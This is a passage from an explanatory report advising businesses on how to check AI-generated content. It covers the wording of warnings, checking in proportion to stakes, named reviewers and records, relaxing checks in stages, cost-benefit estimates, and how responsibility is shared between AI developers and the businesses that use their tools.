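People given such a list may check only what is on it. For example, KPMG's false claim that an airline's robot assistant could change passengers' flights was not a quotation, statistic or legal rule, and it had no citation. A business could add an instruction to confirm any other fact that a customer might act on. Deciding which facts qualify takes judgement, so this instruction will be harder to audit than the others.

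### How to word a warning

Many AI tools display a notice that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues tested reactions to this kind of wording in their survey of US adults. Respondents read sample messages and marked words they liked or found helpful with one highlighter and words they disliked or found unhelpful with another. The researchers then divided the number of people who liked each phrase by the number who disliked it.

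Instructions to check AI output were much more popular than general warnings about mistakes, though more people liked the warnings than disliked them. In one short message, "AI can make mistakes" scored 1.5, while the instruction after it, "Verify the results", scored 4.0. In a longer explanation, a statement that AI can make mistakes scored 1.4, and advice to always check AI-generated information before using it scored 3.9.

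These scores measure how much people like a message, not how it affects their behavior. Someone can approve of "Verify the results" and never verify anything, and an unpopular warning might still make people more careful. To find out which messages work, researchers would have to show different messages to different groups and count how many planted errors each group caught.

Some respondents also wanted to know how to check, and one asked for ways to do it "quickly and easily". Instructions such as "verify the results" and "keep a human in the loop" are too general to help with this. A business could write its own reminder, such as "Open the source of every statistic before you publish", and put it in the template where staff paste their drafts.

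Kelley and colleagues recommend against repeating vague warnings at every prompt, though they think new users may need more reminders. They also suggest telling people that the models keep improving, which was a popular message. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI tools and would benefit from this message. A business that wants its staff to check more has good reason to leave the message out, because people who are more confident in AI report less critical thinking about its output.

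### Matching the check to the stakes

Few businesses can check everything with equal care, so most guidance recommends more checking where a mistake would do more harm. A restaurant, for example, can reasonably spend longer checking its allergen information than checking a post about its new decor. Anthropic's policy bases the amount of checking on the subject, and the Australian practices recommend testing in proportion to risk.

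Someone has to judge the stakes before checking the content, and people often judge by the type of document. A social media post that promises a free dessert to every customer could be expensive, even though such posts seem trivial. Grading individual claims is safer. The EU guidelines take a similar approach to product descriptions, since a single health claim can bring a description within the rules.

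Suppose a shop publishes 20 posts a week, each with six factual claims. At five minutes per claim, checking all 120 would take ten hours. If 30 of them are statistics, quotations or promises, checking only those would take two and a half hours. The shop would still publish some errors among the other 90, such as the wrong founding year for a local market, but few customers would lose money over them.

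### A named person and a record

The Australian practices and the EU exemption both require someone to take responsibility. A named checker could prevent a repeat of *Johnson v. Dunn*, where none of the three lawyers looked up the citations. The checker should be the last person to handle the text, or any later changes should need their approval.

A business that names someone to check AI-generated content also needs to give them time to do it. A manager who has to approve 50 pages before lunch will probably skim them, and then take the blame for any errors. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends giving accountable people the authority, skills and resources to do the job. A checker's authority has to include the power to delay publication.

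The EU guidelines also recommend publishing contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. This could help even a small business that the rules don't cover, because readers who notice a false claim would know whom to tell. Outsiders found many of the errors at Deloitte, EY and KPMG.

When reviewers record the sources they open, other people can audit the check. The record can be as simple as a comment beside each claim with a link and the supporting sentence. The Texas lawyer's staff keep a paper version, since they must supply marked printouts of every case. A business can use these records to calculate its review coverage, and a second person can recheck a few entries without repeating the search.

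Employees can fill in a record carelessly, but asking them to copy the supporting sentence makes this harder than asking them to tick a box marked "checked", because they have to find the passage first. Without a record, the business would have little evidence that anyone had checked, even though some owners may worry that a record showing that an employee opened the right page but misread it would count against them in a dispute.

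Keeping records also takes time. At one minute per claim, the shop with 30 important claims a week would spend another half hour a week. A sole trader who writes and checks everything alone may not find this worthwhile for ordinary posts, though a saved link will help if a customer questions a figure six months later.

### Loosening checks in stages

A business can also start by checking everything and then check less as evidence of accuracy builds up. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system that can prescribe acne treatments, but only from a short list. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

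A business could do the same with AI replies to customer emails. An employee would approve the first 100 before sending them, review the next 400 soon after they went out, and then read a sample every week. Most of the checking would happen early, when the business knows least about the tool.

Checking this many replies gives less assurance than it seems to. If reviewers find no errors in 100 replies, the error rate is probably below 3%, and if they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. These limits assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, the limits rise to 5% and 1%. A business that completes both stages and sends 2,000 replies a month could still be sending up to 20 wrong ones each month.

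Prescribing from a short list is a narrower task than most business writing. An AI tool that answers customers' emails can make up a policy that nobody anticipated, so 500 good replies about delivery times are little evidence of how it will handle a complaint.

Businesses that adopt this method need rules for tightening the checks again. Moving to the next stage should depend on how many errors reviewers found as well as how many replies they read. A business should return to the first stage when it starts using a new AI model, adds a product or changes its returns policy, at least for the replies affected. Some content shouldn't move beyond the first stage. Florida's rule, for example, applies to every citation a lawyer makes.

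### When checking takes as long as AI saves

Thorough checking can use up the time AI saves, as some people object, but writing without AI involves checking too. Someone who researches an article properly opens the sources before writing it. With an AI draft, that work comes after the writing.

A business can estimate whether AI still saves time. Suppose a tool saves a hotel manager 60 minutes on a blog post with eight factual claims. At five minutes per claim, checking takes 40 minutes:

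60 − 8 × 5 = 20 minutes saved

With 12 such claims, the tool would save no time. The manager could cut some of them, or give the tool the source documents and ask it to link each claim to a passage. If that reduced checking to two minutes per claim, the tool would save 44 minutes on the post with eight claims. If checking still took longer than the tool saved, the manager would do better to write the post without AI.

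Leaving some claims unchecked may also make financial sense. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and an error would cost the business £50. The expected loss is £1 per claim. A five-minute check by an employee paid £20 an hour costs £1.67, which is more than it saves. If an error would cost £1,000, the expected loss rises to £20 and the check is worthwhile.

But this calculation includes only the business's own losses. A traveller who misses a flight because a hotel published the wrong bus timetable may never complain, in which case the hotel loses nothing. Businesses left to themselves will therefore check less than their customers would want, which is an argument for legal duties as well as voluntary guidance.

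Professional firms can often charge for the time they spend reviewing AI drafts. Formal Opinion 512 allows US lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for the time they spend prompting the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours that AI saved.

### How much should developers do?

Developers' terms place most of the responsibility on users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer". This is reasonable when the user is a lawyer, but harder to justify for a café owner who can't negotiate the terms or measure how often a tool is wrong.

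Developers can prevent some errors much more easily than their customers can. If a developer makes its product confirm that a web page exists before citing it, thousands of businesses no longer have to find the dead link. Developers also have test results that customers lack, and they know when they are about to replace a model. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks them to share known limitations, test methods and results with the businesses that use their systems, while protecting commercially sensitive information. It advises those businesses to specify in their contracts what information they need from suppliers. A large retailer can insist on this, but a café that pays for a monthly subscription has to accept the standard terms, so it will probably get the same information only through regulation or competition.

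Kelley and colleagues are also wary of leaving too much of the checking to users, and they call for better tools to verify AI output. A tool that showed the supporting passage beside each claim would make checking sources much faster.

Other errors are outside a developer's control. OpenAI can't know that Tarnside guarantees its bottles for two years unless someone at Tarnside tells the model, and it can't stop an employee from pasting an old price into a finished page. If developers had to pay for every false sentence their customers published, they might refuse to answer ordinary business questions, and their customers would have less reason to check.

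Guidance could sensibly divide responsibility between AI developers and businesses according to what each can see. Developers would be responsible for invented sources and for telling customers about known weaknesses and model changes. Businesses would be responsible for their own prices, terms and promises, and for the final decision to publish. Both would be responsible for misdescribed sources, because a developer can make the tool display the relevant passage but someone at the business still has to read it.
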